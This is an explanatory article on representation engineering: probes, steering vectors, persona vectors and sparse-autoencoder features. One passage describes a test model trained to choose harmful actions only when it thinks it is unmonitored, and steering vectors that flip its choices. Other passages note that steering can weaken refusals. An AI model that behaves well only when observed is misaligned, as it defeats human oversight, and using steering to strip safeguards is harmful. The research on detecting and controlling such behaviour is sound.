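# Linking Concepts to Internal Features of Language Models in Order to Control Them

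## How a concept can have a place inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text. People usually control its behaviour by giving it instructions or training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. A third approach works on the numbers the model computes between receiving a text and producing the next word. If some of those numbers represent a concept, such as refusal, French or a street address, an engineer can monitor them to see when the concept is active, or change them to make it stronger or weaker. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi et al., 2025) drew on more than 130 papers about this approach, most of them less than a year old at the time.

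A handle is anything in or attached to a model that someone can read or set to affect how the model treats a concept. Researchers disagree about how to find good handles and how far to trust them.

### From text to numbers and back

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Northeastern's *Week 2* course notes give its typical length as 768 to 12,288 numbers.

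Most of the work on handles happens in the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time, processes what is there:

new vector = old vector + attention's addition + MLP's addition

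Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so something that layer 10 adds can still be there at layer 30. An engineer who adds her own vector is therefore doing the same kind of thing as a layer.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the current position and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes this as reading the prediction directly off the residual stream. The result is a score *s* for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

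probability of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*)

Suppose the text so far is "She lives at 14 Elm" and only three continuations are possible: "Street" with a score of 2, "Road" with 1 and "Lane" with 0. Their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the final vector is changed so that the score of "Lane" rises to 2, the probabilities become 42, 16 and 42 per cent. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Every method of internal control, however early in the stack it intervenes, has to affect the choice of token through these final scores.

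### Concepts as directions

The argument that a language model can be controlled through concepts in its residual stream relies on the linear representation hypothesis. The common form of this hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, or vector, in activation space. The idea goes back to older word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to the vector for "queen". Most later work borrows its wording of the hypothesis from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

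That wording ran two claims together, as Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One claim is that each concept occupies a single line in the space. The other is that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and Olah regards this as the one that matters. It has two parts. Concepts combine by adding: if a text is about a cat and is also happy, its activation contains the vector for "cat" plus the vector for "happy". And intensity is length, so that a stronger presence of a concept is the same vector, only longer. Written out,

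activation = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

where *a*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i* and *z*ᵢ is how strongly the text expresses it. On Olah's reading a concept may even take up several dimensions, as the days of the week might, so long as it adds to other concepts and scales in this way.

The sum can have many more terms than the vector has numbers. Researchers call this superposition, and it works because any one text expresses only a few of the possible concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives how long the vector must be to hold *m* concepts if at most *k* are present at once. If any decoding procedure is allowed, a length proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. If each concept has to be readable with a single dot product, the length must grow roughly with the square of *k*. Even then, the number of concepts can be exponential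 in the length of the vector. However, the concepts overlap slightly, so changing one can also affect others.

How much of this holds in real models has to be tested, and there are known exceptions. Some models, for example, lay out numbers along a spiral. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that the general question has no answer. A claim can be refuted only if it names the concept, the model, the place in the model and the texts. Claims about handles should be just as specific, because a direction for "home address" belongs to one model and one layer, and has been tested only on a certain kind of text.

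### Reading and writing

A direction can be used to read a concept or to write it. Reading means measuring how much of the concept an activation contains, usually by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations without changing them. Writing means increasing or decreasing how much of the concept an activation contains, and is generally called steering. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. The simplest kind adds a fixed steering vector multiplied by a number called the strength.

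*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) traces the term "steering vector" to work that Subramani and his colleagues published in 2022, where it meant a vector that makes an unchanged model reproduce one exact sentence. They then subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant and shop reviews from the average for positive ones, and added the difference while the model processed "the desserts were very bland". This had no effect at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the model's output described the desserts as "very tasty".

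The direction that reads a concept well may not write it well. Garg and colleagues' framework shows why by giving every concept two vectors, one for representing it and one for probing it. Their example uses "cat" and "happy"; the numbers here are invented. Suppose the model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). These vectors overlap, so a good probe for "cat" must return zero for "happy", as (1, −1) does. The probe for "happy" is (0, 1). A text with two units of "cat" and three of "happy" has the activation (5, 3), and the probes return 2 and 3.

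Adding the representing vector (1, 0) adds one unit of cat. The result is (6, 3), which the probes correctly read as 3 units of cat and 3 of happy. Adding the *probe* vector (1, −1) instead gives (6, 2), which the probes read as 4 units of cat and 2 of happy, so cat has risen by two units instead of one and happy has fallen by one. The probe is accurate in both cases because its −1 component cancels happy's contribution to the first coordinate, but adding that same component to the text's vector causes the unwanted changes.

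Trained models behave much like this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested three open models on truthfulness and sentiment with a graded series of directions. The series started from the mean difference, the vector from the average activation of texts without the concept to the average of texts with it. Later directions increasingly discounted whatever varies a lot among texts of the same class, as a good probe does. The paper scaled every push to disturb the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences equally, so that no direction would steer better just because the push was stronger. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 per cent of the time. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe moved the model only 21 to 64 per cent as far as steering with the mean difference, which was a clearly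 worse probe. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two without error. But when the researchers added the mean difference between the two groups' activations to the residual stream, the model refused less often and made up more answers. The direction that did produce refusals was a weak detector, and it lay about 83 degrees, nearly a right angle, from even the detector best aligned with it.

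The same team also found a vector that could both detect and control a behaviour. When asked for data in the JSON format, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. Subtracting the unembedding row for the marker from the row for an opening brace gave a vector that distinguished the two formats and, when applied at sufficient strength in layers 20 to 25 of 26, removed the markers every time. This is an easy case because the vector acts almost directly on the scores of two tokens, whereas most concepts that people want to control are less directly tied to the output.

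Lee and colleagues distinguish between a concept's formation and its use, since a concept can form in the activations without the later layers using it to produce the output. Only an intervention can establish use. A probe cannot, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a thermometer.

### Saying what is wanted

Before anyone looks for an internal feature to control a concept, they need a specification of what the control is for. It states which concept is meant, when it should apply, what the output should do, and what must not change. Suppose a firm uses a language model as an office assistant. The model reads the firm's email and customer records, can send messages on behalf of the staff, and must not send out a customer's home address. Trying to fill in the four parts of the specification shows that this rule is less clear than it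 seems.

1. The concept is the place where a customer lives, whether a text gives it in full or only well enough to find the door. Office addresses, email addresses and the verb "to address" do not count.
2. The rule applies to any message, attachment or form that goes to someone outside the firm. (Courier labels go through another system, so there is no exception for deliveries.)
3. The assistant should leave the address out, send the rest, and tell the employee what it omitted.
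4. Employees must still be able to look up a customer's address, the assistant must still give out office addresses, and its letters must not get worse.

The first part, defining the concept, is difficult. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked for written definitions of concepts that are clear, tied to something observable, and fine-grained enough to measure. A definition can fail by leaving its scope open or by making it so narrow that it excludes cases it should include. An expert scored three such definitions of hate-based rhetoric, two drafted by AI and one the researchers had adapted from published work, and gave each 1 out of 5 for clarity.

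The theory of contextual integrity covers the second part. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarises it, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. The same line of text can therefore be harmless in the assistant's reply to a colleague and a breach in its reply to a supplier. A handle that responds only to home addresses is not enough to apply the whole rule, because something must also register who the recipient is.

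*AgentCIScope* (2026) shows this problem in an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which breaks privacy norms while sending an update about a job candidate from material in Gmail and Google Docs. Missing knowledge does not fully explain the problem. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally* (2026) reports that models encode privacy norms with near-perfect accuracy but still violate them in up to 42 per cent of test scenarios. This is another case in which a concept can be read from a model's internals but does not reliably guide its behaviour.

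The fourth part, side effects, is the easiest to forget. A side effect is a change in behaviour that the specification did not include, and people find one only if they look for it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used a separate language model to score each steered text on 67 behaviours, including ones the steering was not meant to change.

The work starts with a specification, followed by a handle, an intervention and a check. For the assistant, the handle might be a direction for home addresses at some middle layer. The intervention might subtract that direction while the assistant writes, or it might leave the activations alone and use a hook, outside code that runs when a condition holds, to stop the message before it is sent. The check would use outgoing mail with and without home addresses, together with the ordinary tasks from part four. Wehner and colleagues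 divide the handle and intervention steps into three, which are identifying a representation, deciding what form it takes (a single direction, say), and using it for control. The specification and the check deserve as much care, because if an address does get out, the cause may be the direction, a definition that omitted flat numbers, or a check that used only tidy, complete addresses.

Researchers use five methods to link a specified concept to something they can adjust inside a model. Some collect texts with and without the concept and learn a direction in the model's activations from the contrast. Others catalogue the features the model has already formed, usually with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into entries of a large learned dictionary), and then search the catalogue. Still others turn the words of a request directly into an internal setting, without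 examples or a catalogue. In models that consist partly of parallel subnetworks called experts, researchers can choose which experts run. A developer who controls the training can also build in named concepts from the start. Supporters of these methods disagree on four questions: whether a feature's label predicts what the feature does, whether internal settings work better than plain instructions, whether those settings stay reliable across strengths, combinations and prompts, and whether they still work after the model changes.

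## Learning a direction from examples

One way to find a model's internal feature for a concept is to start with two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it. In this approach, the examples specify the concept, and a definition is useful mainly for collecting them. A home address, for example, is easier to recognise than to define. Someone writing a definition has to decide in advance whether "the blue house behind the school" counts, while someone sorting examples only has to decide which set that text belongs in.

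Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made the case for this approach with image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Users defined a concept such as "curly" by collecting pictures of it, and as few as 30 from a search engine could be enough. The concept did not have to be a category the classifier was trained on, and users did not have to know much about machine learning.

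### The recipe

Suppose the developer of the office assistant wants a direction for home addresses. She writes a few hundred pairs of messages. The two messages in a pair match as closely as possible, except that one contains a customer's home address and the other an office address. She runs the model on all of them and records the activation at one layer and one token position, often the last. Then she takes the mean difference:

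*v* = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

If activations had only two numbers, and the group means were (3, 1) with a home address and (1, 2) without, the vector would be (2, −1). To steer, she adds a multiple of it at the same layer while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + strength × *v*

A strength of 0.5 moves an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), towards the home-address group. A strength of −0.5 moves it to (0, 1.5), which is the direction she wants if the assistant is to leave addresses out. She can also use *v* for reading. Its dot product with the average home-address message is 5, and with the average office-address message 0. (As Sadeghi and Becker found, though, the mean difference is often not the best probe.)

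*v* contains everything that differs on average between the two groups, including differences unrelated to the concept. If the messages with home addresses also tend to be about deliveries, *v* partly represents deliveries too. The main protection is to use closely matched pairs, and some researchers also use a dictionary of features to remove unrelated parts of the vector afterwards.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

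Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier, rather than subtracting means, to separate the activations of concept pictures from those of random pictures. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector, and used it to measure how much a network relies on a concept when it recognizes a class. For stripes and zebras, the measure is the share of zebra pictures for which a tiny step along the "stripes" vector raises the network's "zebra" score.

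They also saw that any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if the sets are random and the vector means nothing. They therefore relearned each vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its scores consistently differed from the 50 per cent that a meaningless vector would give. Even a vector that passes can capture more than the concept it is named after. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

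*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) derives a direction from a single pair of prompts. In one example, its method, activation addition, runs the model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and adds the scaled result to the activations of a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model continued, "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL raised the share of continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The vector also improved the model's predictions on real sentences about weddings and had little effect on the quality of its predictions on other sentences.

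A single pair gives a noisy direction, and the method did not work for every behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the activation differences from hundreds of pairs. Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, for example whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks, and differed only in the answer letter the researchers added at the end. They recorded the activation at that letter. To steer the model, they added the average difference at every position after the user's prompt.

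Activations at the answer letter always separate into an "A" group and a "B" group, which isn't useful. With a good set of questions, they also separate by behaviour. In Llama 2, this second split appeared about a third of the way through the layers. A developer can check for it before steering. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering worked best at layer 13 and the layers next to it.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when the researchers added the corrigibility vector, and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. The sycophancy vector worked much less well. The average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector and to 0.56 when they subtracted it. Large strengths made free-form text worse for every behaviour, so the researchers used only a narrow range of strengths.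 Computing a vector took under five minutes on one GPU.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave the approach its name and a rationale. They argued that something like honesty is better studied as a pattern across a population of neurons than neuron by neuron. They also collected examples differently, putting each text into a template that prompts the model to consider how much of the concept the text contains. The template was meant to bring out the model's own representation of the concept, and they usually did not use labels. Their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

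### Why subtract the means?

These methods collect similar data but extract different vectors from it. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared them on equal terms. They started with a proof. Suppose the aim is to move each negative activation *h*₋ as close as possible to its positive partner *h*₊ by adding the same vector *v* to all of them. The average error is then

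error(*v*) = average of |*h*₊ − *h*₋ − *v*|²

Setting its derivative to zero gives *v* = average of (*h*₊ − *h*₋), which is the difference of means.

The principal-component method associated with Zou and colleagues instead takes the direction along which the pairwise differences vary most. If every pair differed by exactly (2, −1), the differences would not vary, so the method could not identify a direction. A classifier usually finds roughly the right direction but can return a vector that is much too short. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the difference of means was the most accurate method for all seven behaviours tested with multiple-choice questions. For corrigibility, its accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 82 for the classifier and 68 for principal components. On free-form answers, the classifier's vector had the larger effect for three of the seven behaviours.

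However, the proof covers only distances between activations, and only for texts that start on the negative side. In the example above, adding the full vector moves an activation already at (3, 1) to (5, 0), further out than the average of either group. Im and Li found damage of this kind. On questions the model already answered as desired, adding the difference of means lowered the average probability of the desired answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. It still came out ahead overall because it helped so much on the other questions. The classifier's vector slightly raised the probability on questions the model already got right, perhaps because it moved the activations less. Adding a vector to everything is therefore a poor way to enforce a rule that most messages already obey, so the office assistant would need some test of when to steer.

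### From a written trait to a vector

Writing hundreds of matched pairs for every concept is slow. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that generates the examples automatically from a written description of a character trait.

1. A person names the trait and defines it. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts vectors of the same kind, defines evil as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans", followed by two more sentences on motive.
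2. The pipeline turns the definition into two opposing sets of prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it.
3. The model answers questions under both sets of prompts.
4. The pipeline records the model's activations during the answers that show the trait and the answers that do not, and subtracts the means.
5. The researchers add the vector to the model and check that the trait appears.

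The company's researchers did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

Although the input is a definition, the vector's meaning still depends on examples, which the model generates. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a language model to sort the "evil" answers by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil, which are harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose pride has been hurt, harm in the name of an ideal, and cruelty for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare, so developers probably can't count on an "evil" vector to detect a model that does harm for a cause.

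For monitoring, Anthropic wrote system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the model's activations lay along the vector. This measurement rose before the model began its answer, and it predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. Anthropic's related work on several open models links Assistant-like behaviour to a single direction, the "Assistant Axis", which could show when a chatbot is slipping into another character.

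Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to maths problems, can make it more evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up in general. The researchers first tried subtracting the vector for the bad trait after such training. This reversed the change in character but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then tried adding the vector only during training, and the model mostly kept its good character with little or no loss on MMLU.

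*Where is the Mind?* (2026) helps explain why adding a persona vector during training can keep a model from learning that persona. If training only adds a fixed shift *b* = *αv* to the activations, where *v* is the persona vector and *α* a number, then training and steering have the same effect. Suppose the bad data would teach the model to shift its activations by (2, −1). If the developer adds (2, −1) herself during training, the model already fits the data without learning the shift. When she removes her vector afterward, the shift disappears. Real training does more than add one vector, so the protection is incomplete.

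The same vectors can flag training data that is likely to increase an unwanted trait before a model is trained on it. The researchers used them to score samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and models trained on the lowest-scoring samples usually showed less. This held even after another language model had removed every sample that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining problem samples would be hard for a person to spot, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

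### Training the vector itself

A researcher can also treat the numbers in the vector as something to train. She freezes the model, adds a vector at one layer, and measures how probable the steered model finds the text she wants. Gradient descent then changes the vector a little at a time to make that text more probable. For inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … and desired outputs *y*₁, *y*₂, …, it looks for the *v* that maximises

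P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *v*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*₂, *v*) × …

Training a vector optimises the model's output directly, while a difference of means only matches activations, so its effect on the output has to be found afterwards. *COLD-Steer* (2026) argues that such training takes many passes over the labelled examples, and needs many of them for the vector to work on new inputs.

The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that one example can be enough to learn a direction. The researchers tried this because if a model misbehaves only in rare situations that nobody has found yet, no one can collect examples of the misbehaviour, so there is no contrast to average. They used a test model that others had trained to choose harmful actions only when a scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. They took a single scenario in which the model behaved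 well and trained a vector to change its answer.

On new scenarios, adding the best vector flipped 93.4 per cent of the good choices to harmful ones. Subtracting it flipped 83.4 per cent of the harmful choices to good ones, even though the vector was trained only on scenarios where the model behaved well. Subtracting it where the model already behaved well changed only 1.1 per cent of choices. The creators of the test model had earlier tried contrastive activation addition, also using only scenarios with good behaviour, but their vector produced harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it.

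These percentages are for the best vector, and results varied a lot with the training example. Trying a vector on a few extra prompts gives some idea of whether it will work. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, deals with the problem earlier, by looking for a training example on which the model is neither reliably right nor reliably wrong. Such an example lies near the edge of what the model knows. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

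A trained vector can change the probability of its target text without changing the behaviour the researcher had in mind. If someone starts an answer for Google's Gemma-2-2B-it with a falsehood, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to write "Just kidding!" and then give the facts. Researchers tried to remove this habit with one-example vectors. Steering removed the phrase every time, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without any warning. A vector computed as an ordinary difference of means had the same result.

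Some recent work replaces the target text with a reward. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains steering vectors by reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem several times, and training adjusts the vectors to favour whatever led to correct answers. *Label-free steering* (2026) needs no known answers. It rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts, and trains only about 100,000 parameters. The clearest evidence so far of how much a few fixed vectors can do comes from image generation. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), vectors trained this way on a frozen image model improved it more than full reinforcement learning had, both at writing legible text in pictures and at producing pictures people prefer. Because a reward only scores outcomes, researchers can train such a vector without naming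 a concept, but they then don't know which concept, if any, it represents.

### Concepts that seemed impossible to steer

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) show in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* that when every attempt to find a working direction for a concept seemed to fail, the cause was often the way the direction was extracted. They use a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, academic experts, and people who love a particular place. To get examples of a fear of marriage, they take 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

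The procedure for extracting a direction from these examples builds on a 2025 method that uses recursive feature machines. The machine learns to predict from an activation whether the instruction was present, and the prediction can be nonlinear. At each example, the gradient *g* points in the direction in which changing the activation would alter the prediction fastest. The method multiplies each gradient by its transpose to form a matrix, *gg*ᵀ, averages these matrices over all examples, and takes the top eigenvector, which is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive overall. For example, if every gradient were a multiple of (2, −1), the top eigenvector would lie along (2, −1).

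With this method, the researchers could steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 towards only 49.3 per cent of the concepts. They then changed the token at which they recorded the activation, keeping the model, prompts and learning method the same. Every prompt to this model ends with the same four formatting tokens: a marker that opens the label for the next speaker, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The earlier work had always used the closing marker. Switching to the opening marker raised the share of fears towards which the model could be steered from about 10 per cent to about 75 per cent. For moods, the closing marker worked better, with 99 per cent steerable compared with about 73 per cent at the opening marker.

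Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² possible combinations, far too many to test. The researchers therefore choose the token at each layer that attends most to the added instruction, assuming it holds the most information about the concept. This change alone raised the share of steerable concepts to 78.2 per cent. Other methods of extracting the direction, including difference of means, improved similarly.

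The researchers next changed the labels. An instruction to play someone afraid of snakes matters a great deal for "What is your greatest fear?" and hardly at all for "What color is the sky?", yet ordinary training gives both the label 1, as full examples of the concept. Replacing that label with the chosen token's attention to the instruction raised the share of concepts successfully steered above 90 per cent. The researchers also used attention to rank the layers by their relevance to the concept. Steering every layer still worked best in the small model, while in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, steering about half the layers worked nearly as well as the best choice. The whole procedure steered about 95 per cent of the concepts.

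Davarmanesh and colleagues got their best results from a trained predictor, whereas Im and Li found that the difference of means works better than a trained classifier. Differences in method and data help reconcile these findings. The classifier did poorly in Im and Li's tests largely because its vector was too short, a problem Davarmanesh and colleagues avoid by rescaling their vectors and tuning the strength separately. Im and Li's examples differ in an answer letter, which is either present or absent. Davarmanesh and colleagues use instructions, which can influence one prompt strongly and the next hardly at all, and a plain average gives both prompts the same weight.

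A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model has no direction for a concept, unless the researcher has also varied the token, the layers and the labels. The 95 per cent success rate was measured only on concepts that a single sentence of instruction can bring out. The method needs that sentence to produce its examples, so it cannot help with behaviours that no known prompt brings out, which the one-example vectors were meant to handle.

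## Cataloguing the model's own features first

Learning a direction from examples works only for a concept that someone has already thought of. Some researchers therefore label the model's internal features first, before they have any particular concept in mind. A developer can then look up the concept she wants to control. Building the catalogue takes far more work than learning one direction, but it can cover thousands of concepts, including some that nobody would have thought to collect examples of.

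Since 2023, most of these catalogues have come from sparse autoencoders. In late 2026, several researchers revived the older idea that the model's own neurons are good enough.

### Splitting an activation into features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, on activations from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature values, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. In their version the encoder computes the value of feature *i* as

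*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*r*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the direction for reading the feature, *c*ᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder multiplies each value by the feature's writing direction *w*ᵢ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector *b*:

*y* = *b* + *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions and constants to make this loss as small as possible on average:

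loss = |*x* − *y*|² + *λ*(*f*₁|*w*₁| + *f*₂|*w*₂| + …)

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second part is a penalty that grows with the feature values, which drives most of them to zero, and *λ* sets its strength.

For example, an SAE might have two features, with writing directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no constant vector. If the encoder represents the activation (2, 1.1) as 2 units of the first feature and 1 unit of the second, the decoder rebuilds it as (2, 1), which leaves an error of (0, 0.1).

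Real dictionaries have many more features than the activation has numbers, and the penalty influences which features they contain. If activations like (3, 3) are common, rebuilding one from these two features adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the sum in the penalty. A third feature pointing along the diagonal could rebuild it with a value of about 4.2. The SAE therefore tends to learn a separate feature for a recurring combination, whether or not the model treats that combination as a unit.

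Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They also found that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE has to be to have a feature for it. So an SAE might well have a feature for addresses but none for customers' home addresses.

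### Setting one feature

Researchers often steer a model with an SAE by clamping a feature, which means setting its value to a chosen number *t* at each token the model processes.

1. Encode the activation and decode it again.
2. Subtract the rebuilt activation from the original and keep the difference, which is the error.
3. Replace the chosen feature's value with *t* and decode a second time.
4. Add the error back, and let the model continue from the result.

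In the example, clamping the first feature to 5 changes the rebuilt activation to (5, 1), and adding the error back makes it (5, 1.1). An SAE can miss a third of the variance, so leaving out the error would change much more than the intended feature.

Keeping the error also makes the arithmetic simple. Everything in the reconstruction except the chosen feature cancels out, so that

new *x* = *x* + (*t* − *f*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ

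Clamping is therefore ordinary steering along the feature's writing direction, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is. An activation already at 5 does not move. This should limit the damage that Im and Li found when they added the same vector everywhere. For example, clamping a home-address feature to zero would change nothing in a message where the feature is inactive.

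### Naming the features

An SAE's features have no labels after training. There are far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers leave most of the labelling to a second, stronger language model. They run a large body of text through the original model and the SAE, and collect the passages in which each feature is most active. The second model reads a feature's passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.

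Templeton and colleagues checked four such descriptions by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate them against passages that activated the feature. The scale ran from 0, for a description irrelevant to the text, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies it. They chose the four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the ratings don't show how well descriptions fit the average feature. The test measures only whether the concept is present when the feature is active. For the office assistant, it matters more whether the feature is active when the concept is present, since the assistant may send a home address that fails to activate it. The test also doesn't show whether a description predicts how changing the feature affects the output.

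### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known demonstration of clamping dates from May 2024. One of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE responded to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Features close to it included ones for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, two other San Francisco landmarks.

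The researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude.

This was important because eight months earlier the company had made the method work only on a tiny single-layer model, and nobody knew whether it would work on a commercial one. But it was an easy case for control. Setting a feature's strength far outside its normal range shows that the feature can take over the model's output, but gives little evidence of whether a developer can adjust it finely while the model stays useful.

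*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. The name comes from the strongest activations and fits only those. Using such a feature as a monitor would therefore require an activation threshold, and clamping it to zero would also remove the weak activations, whose role the name does not describe.

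### A catalogue as a development tool

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, is the most thorough attempt to put SAE features to practical use. The team released SAEs for every layer of seven of its Qwen models. These SAEs enforce sparsity directly, by keeping only the 50 or 100 largest feature values at each token and setting the rest to zero. For the 8-billion-parameter model, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, each dictionary has about 64,000 features.

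Developers can search such a catalogue by reading its labels or by comparing texts that contain a concept with texts that don't. To compare them, they encode both sets and look for the features whose average values differ most. Like the methods for learning a direction, this needs examples, but the examples only have to pick out an existing feature. Sometimes one bad answer is enough to find it. When a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt, researchers ranked the features by how active they were in that answer, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English.

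The team also used features to detect toxic text. For each feature, they subtracted the share of clean texts in which it was active from the share of toxic texts in which it was active. They kept up to ten features with the largest differences and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active anywhere in it. On English texts this rule scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the rule reached about 99 per cent of its performance with all of them. Features picked using English texts worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic.

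Another use was to find gaps in the data used to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The team listed safety-related features that the existing examples never activated, had a language model write new examples from the features' labels, and kept only those that activated the features. Training on 4,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 of the new ones gave 77.75 per cent accuracy on a safety test, compared with 71.75 per cent for 8,000 ordinary examples and 78.75 per cent for 120,000. The improvement over 8,000 ordinary examples came entirely from harmless requests, which the model wrongly refused 20.5 per cent of the time instead of 34.5. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose slightly, from 22 to 24 per cent.

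Features can also be used in training. The value of the Chinese feature rises over the few tokens before a model unexpectedly switches to Chinese, so the team added a term to the training loss that penalises unusually high values of that feature on texts in other languages. The share of answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81 to 0.22 per cent in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

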